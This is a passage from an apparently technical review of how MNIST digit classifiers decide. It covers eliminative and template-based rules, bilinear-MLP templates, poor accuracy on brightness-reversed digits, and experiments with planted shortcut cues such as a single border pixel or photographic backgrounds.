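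Parts of digits do appear in a much larger network. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) tracked the small, recurring image patterns that raised a 50-layer ResNet's confidence as it learned to recognise a 7. One was a corner at the centre right, which only a few 2s contain. The network separated 7 from 2 and 6 early in training, but took longer to separate it from 1 and 9, which share several patterns with 7. The method looks for such patterns, so the difference from Anthropic's templates may be due partly to the method rather than the network.

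### Digits identified by ruling out others

In an experiment from around 2020, researchers made an MLP readable by removing most of its weights. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units and was more than 95% accurate before pruning. With 539 of its 26,432 weights left, it reached 90.5%. A second version, which kept every weight in the first layer and removed weights only from the other two, reached 93.5%. The researchers then drew each network as a diagram, with the weights on the pixels shown as small pictures.

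Part of one diagram closely matches the bright-middle rule. When the input was a 1, the network did not label it "0" mainly because of a single weighted sum that picked up ink in the middle of the image. For a 6 that partly resembled a 0, ink in the centre again outweighed the evidence for "0". The same contrast separates 0 from 1 in a two-class template, but this network was trained on all ten digits.

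In the second version, the logit for "2" was about −2.4 for every image, so an image got the label "2" when the other nine logits were all lower. As with the constant logit for "1" earlier, this is partly a matter of convention, but it shows that the network did not need units that detect a 2.

A reader who studied the diagrams concluded that one of the networks identified digits mostly by ruling out the others. Several hidden units acted as "not-a-0", "not-a-4" or "not-a-9" detectors. A "not-a-0" unit responded to ink in the centre, near the corners or at the extreme edges, all places where a 0 has none.

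The two units connected to the output for "1" were "not-a-1" detectors, and both responded strongly to the foot of a 7. The reader attributed this to MNIST's centring of digits by mass. A 7 has most of its ink near the top, so centring pushes its foot down, closer to the edge than the ends of a 1, whose ink is balanced. By the same reasoning, the tail of a 2 can reach a region on the right that a 3 never occupies, because a 3 has more ink on that side and centring moves it left.

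If this is correct, the network tells 1 from 7 without using the 7's top bar, the feature a person would probably mention. Centring a digit by its bounding box instead could make the rule fail while barely changing how the digit looks. The explanation fits the diagrams, but the reader inferred it from a few images and did not retrain the network on digits centred differently. Removing weights also changes the network, so the original may have relied on other cues. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* found that sparser weights make a language model's computation easier to follow but somewhat reduce its ability, just as the MLP's accuracy fell.

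More recent studies also suggest that digit networks combine evidence for and against each digit. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) examines the weights leading to the outputs of an MLP trained with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. Each digit had its own combination of supporting and suppressing features, spread over several units. Calling such a network a template matcher or an eliminator therefore describes only part of what it does.

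Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, measured both kinds of evidence in a LeNet trained on MNIST, with a test accuracy above 99%. For each unit they took 1,024 test images and gave each image a weight of $e^u$, where $u$ is the unit's activity on that image. They then compared the odds of a digit with and without these weights:

$$\text{strength} = \tfrac12 \log\frac{\text{odds with the weights}}{\text{odds without them}}.$$

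A unit's strength for a digit is positive if the unit is more active on that digit and negative if it is less active. One unit had a strength of 2.36 for the digit 3. If a tenth of the images are 3s, this multiplies the odds of a 3 by about 112 and raises their share of the weighted sample to about 93%.

Such a number only measures which images go with high activity, so Hornischer and Leitgeb also intervened on the network. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 units in a hidden layer with the strongest evidence against that digit and pushed their activity far in the opposite direction. This always changed the network's answer, except on images of 1, where it sometimes failed.

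The exception matters here because this change should easily disturb a network that recognised a 1 only by the absence of evidence against it. Either LeNet also has positive evidence for a 1, strong enough to survive the change, or its evidence against a 1 is spread over more than 20 units. The experiment does not show which. Reversing activity and tripling its size can also produce patterns that no real digit would cause.

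### Inverting the features on purpose

In *Classification Based on Missing Features in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Milošević and Racković (2019) built a CNN that had to use absent features. They replaced each of the 800 outputs $f$ of the last convolutional layer with $1-f$ before passing it to the fully connected layers. Their example was a 5, which one could describe as the digit without a closed circle or a sharp corner.

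They tried several training schedules. In one, the network first trained normally for ten passes through the data. Milošević and Racković then froze its filters, reset the fully connected layers and trained those again on the inverted features. In another schedule, the network alternated between normal and inverted features from one pass to the next. They tested all the networks on complete digits and on digits with parts erased. Accuracy on MNIST, in per cent, was as follows:

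| Test images | Standard CNN | Retrained on inverted features | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete digits | 99.13 | 99.18 | 99.05 |
| Top half erased | 44.71 | 52.33 | 41.60 |
| Left half erased | 57.46 | 60.45 | 69.66 |
| Two opposite quarters erased | 52.97 | 55.40 | 62.49 |
| Three squares erased | 40.68 | 41.19 | 46.40 |

The differences are negligible on complete digits, so ordinary accuracy does not indicate which features a network received. They are larger on damaged digits, but they depend on the schedule and on which part of the digit is missing.

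It is doubtful whether these networks classify by absence in a way that a standard CNN does not. The sign-flip argument for pixel templates also applies to learned features, because a standard network with the opposite weights in the layer after those features, and adjusted biases, computes exactly the same function. Inverting the features therefore changes training, and perhaps the solution it finds, but not the functions the network can express.

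The comparison also lacks a control in which a standard network's filters are frozen and its later layers are retrained on the ordinary features. Some of the gain in the third column could therefore come from the retraining. A network that had inverted features from the start and was not retrained did better on three of the four kinds of damage but worse on the fourth, scoring 34.62% against 40.68%. The researchers imposed the inversion, so the results can't show that networks develop it without intervention.

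Negative weights already let an ordinary network use absence. *What is Missing?* (2026) uses "encoded absence" only for units that a concept actively inhibits, not for units that simply don't respond to it. The negative weights on the ring in the nine-pixel example meet this condition because ink there lowers the score for "1". According to the paper, feature visualisation by maximising activity cannot explain such units.

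### Templates that match an image and its negative

A bilinear MLP is a design that makes the weights themselves easier to analyse. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs and applies no other nonlinear step. Every logit then depends only on products of pairs of pixels, and standard linear algebra can rewrite it as

$$z = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Each eigenvector $v_i$ is a template of pixel weights, and $\lambda_i$ gives the size and sign of its effect. Computing them requires no MNIST images.

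Because the match is squared, a large negative match counts as much as a large positive one. If the weights of $v_i$ add up to zero, then $v_i\cdot(1-x) = -v_i\cdot x$, so an image $x$ and its negative $1-x$ produce the same squared value. In a linear classifier, the same reversal would change the sign of the score.

Casper's labels suit a bilinear network well. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a new one on the task, which they describe as similarity to the hinted 1 or to its negative. The weights had one large positive eigenvalue ($\lambda$). In its template, the shape of the 1 had one sign and the surrounding area had the other, so this single template served the same function as the two groups of detectors in the original CNN.

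The recovered rule shows why one template is enough. The middle of the band is at −49.2 and the band extends 18.7 points either way, so an image belongs to the outer class when

$$(r(x)+49.2)^2 > 350.$$

This is one squared template with a shift and a threshold. The shift and the threshold need bias terms, and Pearce and colleagues found that networks without bias terms generalised poorly on this task. The remaining templates, including one that penalised diagonal strokes, had small effects and fitted peculiarities of the training images. They disappeared under stronger regularisation, which discourages such fitting. The result confirms that a network trained on these labels can hold the rule in a simple form, but it does not show how the original CNN worked, because the method cannot be applied to that architecture.

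An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), found less tidy templates for "1" in a network trained on the ordinary ten labels. The three images that most activated the strongest positive template were all 4s. The strongest negative template responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so the researchers expected it to cancel the effect of the 4s. The other positive templates contained strokes at various slants, and one contained two slants with opposite signs. The network therefore appears to recognise a 1 by its upright strokes and lack of a crossbar. This is closer to the intended rule than a bright middle is, but the interpretation is based on only a few pictures.

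The network in the later paper sometimes chose a digit by ruling out the others. For a badly drawn 5, the positive evidence for 5, 6 and 8 was about equal, and the network correctly chose 5 because the negative templates suppressed 5 least. Other negative templates detected strokes that would turn one digit into another, such as a stroke closing the top of a 4, which would make it a 9.

The leading templates were fairly stable across networks of the same size trained from different starting points, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Keeping only about ten templates per digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) repeated the analysis with a different activation function and found similar templates. The similarity was at least 0.95 for the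 most important templates and at least 0.5 for the rest.

### Weights at the edge of the image

Without regularisation, many templates also had large weights near the edge of the image, where MNIST digits rarely have ink. A few unusual training images can set these weights, and they don't affect most test images. In the June 2024 experiments by Pearce and colleagues, adding random noise to the inputs of each layer during training removed the large edge weights and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%.

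In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues tested whether the edge weights matter. They used the templates, without any trial images, to construct a faint pattern confined to outer pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images, and added it to ordinary digits. The pattern lowered the accuracy of the unregularised network and steered its answers towards a chosen digit more effectively than a scrambled pattern did. This is stronger evidence than the pictures of weights alone, because the researchers used the weights to predict a change in behaviour and then observed it.

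Shifting, rotating or blurring the training images made the edge patches smoother but did not solve the problem. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had no visible effect on it.

*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compared two MNIST classifiers, each with one layer of weights and no hidden units. One was trained with cross-entropy, the standard objective for softmax probabilities, and the other with harmonic loss, which pulls each class's weights towards the centre of that class. The harmonic-loss classifier's weights looked like average digits and were almost exactly zero at most edge pixels. The cross-entropy classifier's weights did not look like digits, and many of its edge weights were not zero. Test accuracy was 92.50% with cross-entropy and 92.49% with harmonic loss.

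The training objective alone can determine whether a classifier learns a picture of a 1 or a set of contrasts with other digits, even when accuracy is nearly the same. Learning a picture does not prove that the classifier has better rules, because a template of the average 1 is still tied to fixed pixels and could fail on a 1 that is shifted or reversed in brightness.

### How far an explanation reaches

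The second part of Casper's puzzle was a small transformer trained to label pairs of numbers. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how it computed its answers but argued that nobody could recover the labelling rule from it, because the network hadn't learned the rule. It seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby training examples. Casper accepted the solution and took it as a warning against assuming that networks contain simple programs. A digit network may likewise have no short rule to find, even when researchers can follow every step of its arithmetic.

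When a network has a rule, the evidence for it usually comes from MNIST images. The V-shaped plot, Anthropic's dictionary features and LeNet's units for and against a digit all describe activity on ordinary digits. Units that act as "1" detectors on those images may behave differently on others. The resampling test has the same limit because it only swaps activity between MNIST images.

The recovered rule can be applied to new images, such as the negatives of digits. The hinted 1 has almost no ink in the margin, so the 384 or more bright margin pixels in a negative lower the score $r$ by about 192 on their own. The hinted 1 would need a stroke of around 250 pixels to bring the score back up to the middle band, while the average MNIST digit has about as much ink as 100 fully bright pixels. The rule therefore assigns the negative of practically every digit to the outer class, whatever its shape.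 Heimersheim and Hobbhahn checked one such negative, that of the hinted 1, and the network classified it as the rule predicts. For the negatives of other digits, the formula gives only a prediction, and the rule disagrees with the network on about 4% of ordinary images.

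## Tests on digits with brightness reversed

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested one network on one negative. Other researchers have trained a network on ordinary digits and counted how many of thousands of negatives the network labeled correctly. A rule based on stroke shape should still work on negatives, but a rule based on bright pixels in particular places should fail.

People read white chalk on a blackboard about as easily as black ink on paper. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, measured how well people recognise negatives of traffic signs. Ten people matched each sign to one of 43 classes, using a reference picture of every class, and did not know that some of the images were negatives. Their accuracy fell from 98.5% on the original images to 97.3% on negatives in colour, and from 98.0% to 96.4%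 in greyscale. The researchers did not run this test with digits, and only remark that people usually recognise negatives easily.

### Results for plain networks

*Deep Neural Networks Do Not Recognize Negative Images* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2017) is a shorter version of the same work, published earlier that year. A CNN with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 200 units classified 99.20% of ordinary test images correctly but only 6.68% of negatives (misquoted as 6.58% in a later replication). The negatives were made from the training images, so new handwriting cannot explain the drop.

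Hosseini and Poovendran concluded that the network assigns negatives to classes at random, but its accuracy of 6.68% is too low for that. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and giving every image the same label would be right at least 9% of the time, the share of the rarest digit. Over tens of thousands of images, a lower score means that the labels still depend on the digit, but in a way that makes the correct label less likely than chance.

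They also trained versions of the network on adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause mistakes, with a limit ε on the change to each pixel. Accuracy on negatives was 6.72% with ε = 0.05, 3.89% with 0.1 and 6.24% with 0.2. It rose to 16.69% only with ε = 0.5, which is large enough to turn both dark and bright pixels mid-grey.

In the revised version, Hosseini and colleagues used LeNet-5 and made the negatives from the test images. Accuracy on negatives was now 34.65%. When they added shifted and mirrored copies of the training digits, it dropped to 12.38%, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. They repeated this several times with similar results.

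A programmer then rebuilt the first network in Keras, a neural network library, and had to guess some details, including the optimiser and the size of the pooling windows. This copy classified 47.64% of the negative test images correctly. Training with random noise of up to half the brightness range raised that to 54.97%. The programmer also tried $-x$ as the input, which leaves the background at 0 and gives the strokes negative values. The network classified 13.49% of those images correctly.

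Two later papers used plain CNNs as a baseline: *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) and *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues, 2021). The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the CNNs trained without negative images.

| Network | Ordinary test images | Negatives |
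|---|---|---|
| CNN, Hosseini and Poovendran | 99.20 | 6.68 |
| Replication of that CNN | 99.10 | 47.64 |
| LeNet-5, Hosseini and colleagues, 2017 | 99.21 | 34.65 |
| LeNet-5 with shifted and mirrored digits, same study | 99.25 | 12.38 |
| CNN with six convolutional layers, Hosseini and colleagues, 2018 | 99.5 | 28.3 |
| Plain CNN, Babaiee and colleagues | 99.1 | 29.0 |

Every network in the table does far worse on negatives. How much worse varies enormously, even between two networks of nearly the same design.

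### Linear classifiers and MLPs

In the 2018 study, Hosseini and colleagues also tested a linear softmax classifier, which got 0% of the negative images right, and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which got about 8%.

The zero follows almost entirely from algebra. The reversal formula for a two-class score also holds for each of the ten logits:

$$z_k(1-x) = C_k - z_k(x), \qquad C_k = \sum_i w_{k,i} + 2b_k.$$

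Suppose the classifier labels an ordinary image correctly as digit $y$, so that $z_y(x)$ is the largest logit. It labels the negative correctly only if, for every other digit $j$,

$$C_y - C_j > z_y(x) - z_j(x) > 0.$$

That requires $C_y$ to be the largest of the ten constants, so at most one digit can keep its correct label under reversal. If that digit's constant is not large enough, no digit does.

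Training on negatives doesn't help a linear classifier either. When Hosseini and colleagues trained one on ordinary and negative digits together, its accuracy was about 15% even on the training images. They attribute this to the data not being linearly separable, but the linear classifier with the lowest training loss would in fact ignore the image and always answer with the most common digit, which would be right about 11% of the time. This is because reversing every image leaves the training set unchanged, so any set of templates fits it as well as the opposite templates with adjusted biases. Since the training loss is convex, the average of the two, which has weights of zero everywhere, fits at least as well as either.

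MLPs don't have this limit, since the same MLPs reached high accuracy on both kinds of image when trained on both. Their 8% accuracy on reversed digits therefore came from what they learned from ordinary digits.

### Why the results vary so much

Some of the variation may come from pixels that are dark in every training image. As in a linear classifier, their weights keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. The argument is a derivation from how training works, and none of these studies tested it directly. In an MLP, the gradient for the weight from pixel $i$ to hidden unit $j$ is

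$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ji}} = \delta_j\,x_i,$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\delta_j$ is its sensitivity to the unit's total input. The gradient is zero whenever $x_i$ is.

The zero gradients are easy to find. In *Zero gradient in firt layer*, a PyTorch forum thread, a user plotted the first-layer gradient of an MNIST network and attributed the zeros to the dark borders of the images. Darren Cook, in *Warning message while training the Model* (2018), similarly explained a software warning about constant pixels by noting that some pixels, such as those in the four corners, are 0 in all 42,000 images of one training set. The constant pixels are fewer than the 384 outside a central 20 × 20 box, because centring by mass pushes some strokes into the margin. But if a pixel is lit in only a few images, its weights get so few updates that they behave almost like those of a constant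 pixel.

If $B$ is the set of pixels that were always dark, a negative gives hidden unit $j$ an extra input of

$$R_j = \sum_{i\in B} w_{ji}.$$

With 100 such pixels and starting weights of variance 1/784, a common choice for images of this size, $R_j$ has a standard deviation of about 0.36. This is about the size of the effect an average digit has on the unit before training. The extra input is the same for every negative but depends on the random starting weights, so it would bias each network towards a few labels, which would differ between networks.

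Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) formally analyze part of this in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They study networks with one hidden layer whose training data leave some directions of the input space unused. The first-layer weights keep their starting values in those directions, so the network's output is very sensitive to changes along them. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones reduces this sensitivity.

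They also prove that a small change in the unused directions can flip a label, but this result is of little use here. With 784 pixels, it covers only networks with at most three hidden units, because it requires so many unused directions. The change is also calculated from the network's weights, whereas a negative brightens the whole border regardless of the weights.

Most of the variation in the table is between CNNs, and the argument needs an extra step for them. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so the strokes train all of them. But the first fully connected layer usually has separate weights for each position. If a filter outputs 0 on a dark background, the weights applied to its output in the corners are never trained. A bright background can make that output positive, so that those untrained weights affect the network's output.

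Two results suggest that the border is not the main reason for the failures. The input $-x$ keeps the border at 0, but accuracy in the replication was much lower on $-x$ than on $1-x$. Shifting the training digits moves ink into the margin, which should train more of the weights there, but LeNet-5 then got fewer negatives right. The mirrored copies may also have contributed to that drop. The reversed strokes alone seem enough to make the networks fail, though untrained weights could explain why similar networks disagree.

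Other differences between the studies also affect the scores. In the 2017 experiments, accuracy on negatives fell as training went on, so the score depends on when training stops. In the 2018 study, the CNN scored 28.3% with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's inputs to a standard mean and spread, and 12.2% without it.

Repeated runs of one network would be the best guide to the effect of the random start. Babaiee and colleagues report 29.0 ± 10.1% over six runs, but they describe the ±10.1 as a standard deviation "computed with a confidence level of 99.9%", so it is unclear whether it is the spread of the runs or a wider interval around their average. Nobody seems to have set the border weights to zero after training and tested the negatives again.

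### Networks that do recognise negatives

To help a CNN cope with changes in lighting, Babaiee and colleagues added two fixed filters inspired by the retina, where some cells respond to a bright spot on a dark surround and others to a dark spot on a bright one. The "on" filter has positive weights in the centre and negative weights around them, and the "off" filter has the same weights with the signs reversed. Each feeds its own branch, which has half the usual number of trained filters, so the total number of trained weights stays the same.

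In each filter the weights add up to zero. Away from the edges of the image, this gives

$$K_{\text{on}} * (1-x) = -K_{\text{on}} * x = K_{\text{off}} * x,$$

where $*$ means sliding the filter across the image. Reversing the brightness therefore just swaps the two filters' outputs. The network reached 93.9 ± 1.2% on negatives without having seen any in training, and 99.1% on ordinary digits, the same as the plain CNN.

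A third network, with only a fixed bright-centre filter, reached 35.7 ± 4.9%. That suggests the pair of filters is important, although this network also differed in other ways. Babaiee and colleagues explain the result by a swap in which the on filter extracts from dark strokes what the off filter extracts from bright ones. The swap alone doesn't guarantee the right label, because the two branches train separately and can use the same pattern differently, so it remains partly unexplained why the network tolerates the exchange so well.

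In the 2018 study, Hosseini and colleagues instead varied the training, producing three CNNs that all reached 99.5% on ordinary digits. The first, trained without negatives, scored 28.3% on them. The second, also trained on negatives with the correct labels, scored 99.5%. For the third, the researchers moved the label of each negative up by one, so a reversed 0 counted as a "1", a reversed 1 as a "2", and so on. This network scored 0% on negatives when judged by the correct labels, and gave the altered label to 99.5% of the negative test images.

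This third network had learned that a reversed 0 is a "1", because reversed 0s were labelled "1" in its training data. It had also learned to recognise ordinary 1s, and its accuracy on ordinary digits was no lower than the others'.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether a network can apply what it learns from some digits' negatives to another digit's. They trained on all the ordinary digits plus the negatives of nine of them, and tested on the negatives of the tenth. Averaged over all ten choices of digit, the CNN scored 97.7% with batch normalisation and 0% without it. MLPs scored 0% either way. Adding negatives removed one shortcut but created another, since a bright background in this training set always meant that the image was not the tenth digit. A score of 0% is therefore a reasonable outcome.

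The benefit of batch normalisation must come from the weights that the network learns. It does not simply correct the brightness of the test images, because in standard use it applies fixed averages from training once the network is finished. Neither dropout nor a penalty on large weights improved the results for the missing digit. This is consistent with the border argument, because the negatives of the other nine digits had already lit the border pixels in training.

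Negative letters can also teach a network to recognise negative digits. The letters came from notMNIST, a collection of images of the letters A to J in many typefaces. A CNN trained first on ordinary and negative letters, and then only on ordinary digits, scored 95.4% on negative digits. When the negative letters had shifted labels, it scored about 30%, no better than when it started from random weights. A CNN trained on letters and digits together scored 99.8%.

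Accuracy on negative digits fell to 0% when the joint training included only 10 to 100 negative letters, but reached 99% with 10,000. The letters had their own ten labels in this experiment, so a network could treat a bright background as a sign that the image was a letter. Images of random noise and their negatives did not help, and accuracy stayed at about 30%.

### Reversed faces and photographs

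Reversed brightness can also be hard for people. *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness* (Zhao, Parde and Tong, 2025) compared how well people and two CNNs, AlexNet and VGG19, identified ten celebrities. On slightly blurred photographs, people were right 97.1% of the time and the networks 96.7%. Reversing the brightness reduced accuracy to 69.8% for people and 24.2% for the networks.

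Unlike with digits, much of the information about a face's form comes from shading, and reversal turns shadows into highlights. People score 27 points lower on reversed faces even though they know what a face looks like, so someone can have a good description of an object and still depend somewhat on brightness. The networks' much larger loss suggests that they depend on it more.

The effect is smaller in larger and more recent systems. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open-weight vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Inverting the colours lowered scores by an average of 10.1 percentage points on MMBench, a test of mostly visual questions, and by 1.4 points on MMMU-Pro, a test of expert reasoning. The models scored 85 to 91% on MMBench with unaltered images. Part of the difference between the two tests arises because seeing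 the image adds 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Inversion also changes the correct answer to a question about colour, so the loss on MMBench may not all come from failing to recognise things.

### What failure on negatives proves

The test may not show which rule a network has learned, because negatives are so unfamiliar that the network might fail on them whatever the rule. The average MNIST pixel has a brightness of about 0.13, which becomes 0.87 in a negative, and no training image is close to that bright.

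Unfamiliarity alone can't explain why the plain CNN scored 29.0% on negatives and the one with on and off filters scored 93.9%, because negatives were equally new to both. Dark digits on a bright background are also common, since most people write that way. Santilli, in *activatedgeek lenet 5 use onnx for inference*, drew digits with a mouse for a trained LeNet-5 and found that it worked well with white on black, but its accuracy became "terrible" with black on white.

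Negatives also contain enough information for even a small MLP to classify them. In *Inverted MNIST Digit Data*, gus s trained a network with 64 hidden units on digits with a bright background and got 91.8% on test images of the same kind, against 96.4% with a dark background. Another forum user trained for longer and got 93.5% and 97.3%, then nearly closed the gap by applying batch normalisation to the input.

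Failure on digits with brightness reversed shows that a network's rule depends on whether the strokes are brighter or darker than their background, but it doesn't identify the rule. A network that recognised a 1 by its bright upright line and a 0 by its bright closed ring would also fail, because its descriptions of the digits' shapes, though correct, would apply only to bright strokes.

To show that "1" means a reversed 0, researchers would need to know which wrong labels the network gives to negatives. A confusion matrix, which counts how often images of each digit receive each label, would show this. The important entry is the share of negative 0s labeled "1". This share has to be compared with those for other digits, because if negative 3s and 8s are labeled "1" just as often, the network may be giving that label to any bright image. With only two classes, the matrix would be much less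 informative, because every mislabeled negative 0 would be a "1".

None of these studies discusses that share. Hosseini and colleagues came closest in 2017, when they published a confusion matrix for LeNet-5 on negative test images. They observed that the network still partly recognised the digits and that its answers leaned towards 4 and 6. A general preference for "1" would have fit the reversed-0 account better, but a lean towards 4 and 6 across all ten digits doesn't rule out a preference for "1" on the 0s.

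## Networks trained on data with a planted cue

Proving that a network uses a shortcut is hard when nobody knows in advance what the shortcut would be. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a cue. They add a feature to the training images that predicts the label, then test the network on images where that feature is missing or indicates the wrong digit. If accuracy falls sharply, the network depended on the cue.

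Removing the cue tests whether a network can classify the digit without it, while swapping the cue tests whether the network's label follows the digit or the cue when the two conflict. A network that has learned both may pass the first test and fail the second.

### Half-inverted MNIST

*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) describes the closest documented case to a "1" learned as a reversed "0". Du inverted the training images of the digits 0 to 4, making them dark on a bright background, and left 5 to 9 unchanged. Du then tested a ResNet-18 on the MNIST test digits, once with all of them unchanged and once with all of them inverted.

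The network consistently labelled images with a bright background 0 to 4 and images with a dark background 5 to 9, and chose among the five remaining labels by shape. As a formula, the rule is

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{k\in Y_b}\, p(k \mid \text{shape}), \qquad Y_{\text{bright}}=\{0,\dots,4\},\quad Y_{\text{dark}}=\{5,\dots,9\},$$

where $b$ is the brightness of the background. An ordinary 4 has a dark background, which rules out the label "4". The network called most of these 4s "9", and most ordinary 3s "5". The reverse happened on the inverted test set:

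| Shape | Bright background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "4", as in training | mostly "9" |
| 9 | mostly "4" | "9", as in training |
| 3 | "3", as in training | mostly "5" |
| 5 | mostly "3" | "5", as in training |

The network had in effect learned "4" as a reversed "9". During training it had to distinguish reversed 4s from reversed 0s, 1s, 2s and 3s, but never from reversed 9s. It didn't need the feature a person would use, whether the top of the digit is open or closed, because the background already separated every 4 from every 9.

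On the original test set, this rule can be correct only for the digits 5 to 9, which are a little under half of the images. On held-out digits inverted in the same way as the training images, it would cause no errors of this kind. Du found the same pattern in an MLP with ten hidden layers.

Du's experiment only partly matches the case of the reversed "0". Du created the contrast by inverting half of the classes, whereas ordinary 0s and 1s already have the contrast between a ring and a stroke. Both digits were in the inverted half, so the experiment does not test that pair.

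Du built other datasets to see which of two features a network uses first. In one, each training image combined a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, with a digit in a separate channel. Cars and cats came with a 1, dogs and trucks came with a 2, and each image was labelled with the class of its photograph. Du then tested the network on every combination. It labelled 99.73% of the images containing a 1 as a car or a cat, and 99% of the dogs paired with a 1 as cats. When the labels followed the digits instead, the network largely ignored the photographs and was right 99.24% of the time. A white patch in one corner took priority over the digit, as the digit had over the photograph.

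Du also retrained only the network's last layer on freely paired photographs and digits to see whether the network could recover. Accuracy rose from 49.24% to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on the photographs alone. The layer below therefore seems to have lacked some of the information needed to tell the photographs apart.

### A single pixel against a whole digit

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) lit one pixel on the left border of each training digit, at a height that indicated its label. A ResNet made no mistakes on the training images, but misclassified 73.80% of the test digits when the pixel was removed. In a second version, each digit class had its own type of background texture. After the researchers shuffled the textures, the error rate was 87.83%, close to the 90% expected from guessing.

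Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, repeated the pixel experiment with a ResNet-20. The network could reach 99.55% on plain MNIST, but when they trained it with the pixel it again failed on digits without one. (They give the original accuracy after removal as 13%, but the published error rate corresponds to 26.2%.)

To explain the preference, Wolff and Wolff used simpler images in which they could control every feature. They made ten features (three shapes, three textures and four colours) and defined each class as a combination of two, such as a plus sign with a blue circle. They trained a ResNet-18 on five such classes, then showed it new combinations of features taken from different classes and recorded which feature decided the label.

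The network more often relied on features that covered more pixels. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, its preferences reversed, and when the features were the same size, it showed no general preference for shape, texture or colour. The network labelled fewer images by the blue circle when the circle's hue varied from image to image, when the circle looked more like the green circle of another class, or when the circle was missing from some of the training images of its own class.

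Wolff and Wolff attribute the single pixel's success as a cue, despite the digit's much larger size, to noise in the digits. Handwriting varies, but the pixel is the same in every image of a class. They tested this by keeping only the training digits closest to their class average, as measured inside another ResNet-20, and reducing the share kept in steps from 100% to 1%.

As the training digits became more alike, the network got better at classifying test digits without the pixel and worse at classifying the pixel without a digit. At the 5% setting, it did fairly well on the full range of test digits. At intermediate settings, it did well on the digit and pixel together but poorly on either alone. Smaller selections also contain fewer different digits, so variation was not the only thing that changed. Even so, whether a network learns to use the same pixel can depend on the digits that appear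 with it.

Whether a network learns to rely on a pixel can also depend on chance. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained very small CNNs to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a coloured pixel in the upper-left corner that always matched the label. The runs differed only in their random seeds. Many networks were about equally accurate with and without the pixel for a long time before their accuracy without it fell. In one batch of runs, at least 84 networks never developed a lasting gap between the two accuracies.

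Monin then tried to predict the failure without using any images that lacked the pixel. A logistic regression took nine quantities recorded during training, including the loss, the gradient size and the network's average confidence. For each, it used the current value and the mean, spread and slope over the last 100 steps. Its task was to predict whether a lasting gap of more than five percentage points would begin within the next 200 steps.

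The predictor was right 74% of the time on held-out runs, where a gap was near in half the cases. A predictor based only on how long training had lasted was right 50% of the time. On networks that never developed a gap, the first predictor raised a false warning in 3% of the windows it examined, compared with 75% to 82% for a version that used only current values. Much of the information therefore came from recent changes in training.

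The prediction did not transfer well to another architecture. On a small MLP, the full predictor was right 58% of the time. A version that used only confidence and entropy (a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probability over the labels) was right 65% of the time. Monin also excluded runs in which the gap appeared too early, so the result applies to networks that relied on the digits for a while before switching to the pixel. This kind of warning might not work for a network that learned the pixel from the start.

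### Digits on photographs

An experimenter can make the cue harder to learn without changing the digits. In *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) placed black silhouettes of MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each digit had its own set of $N$ photographs, with $N$ between 1 and 64. The photograph always determined the label, but with a larger $N$ the network had more photographs to learn.

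For the main test, Hidayat kept the same photographs but reassigned the sets to different digits. When each digit had only a few backgrounds, a LeNet-style CNN labelled almost every test image by its background. It was right 37.5% of the time with four backgrounds per digit, 71.3% with eight, and more than 91% with 32. A control network trained on digits without backgrounds reached about 94%, so the silhouettes contained enough information to identify most of the digits.

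Hidayat also tested ensembles, in which several networks are trained separately and their probabilities averaged. With eight backgrounds per digit, an ensemble of eight networks raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4% and reduced the share of images labelled according to their background from 26.9% to 16.3%. With four backgrounds, the ensemble raised accuracy by less than five percentage points, and with 32 there was little room for improvement.

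The ensemble's 88.4% and 16.3% add up to more than 100%, so some digits must have kept their own backgrounds after the reassignment, and some of the answers counted as following the background were correct. The 16.3% is therefore an imperfect measure of the shortcut, although the measure did fall as accuracy rose.

Averaging can only help if the networks make different mistakes. Each member was trained separately, in the same way as a single network, so the ensemble must have helped by cancelling some of its members' errors, not by making them rely less on the background. When every member had learned the backgrounds, they made the same mistakes, so averaging could not cancel them.

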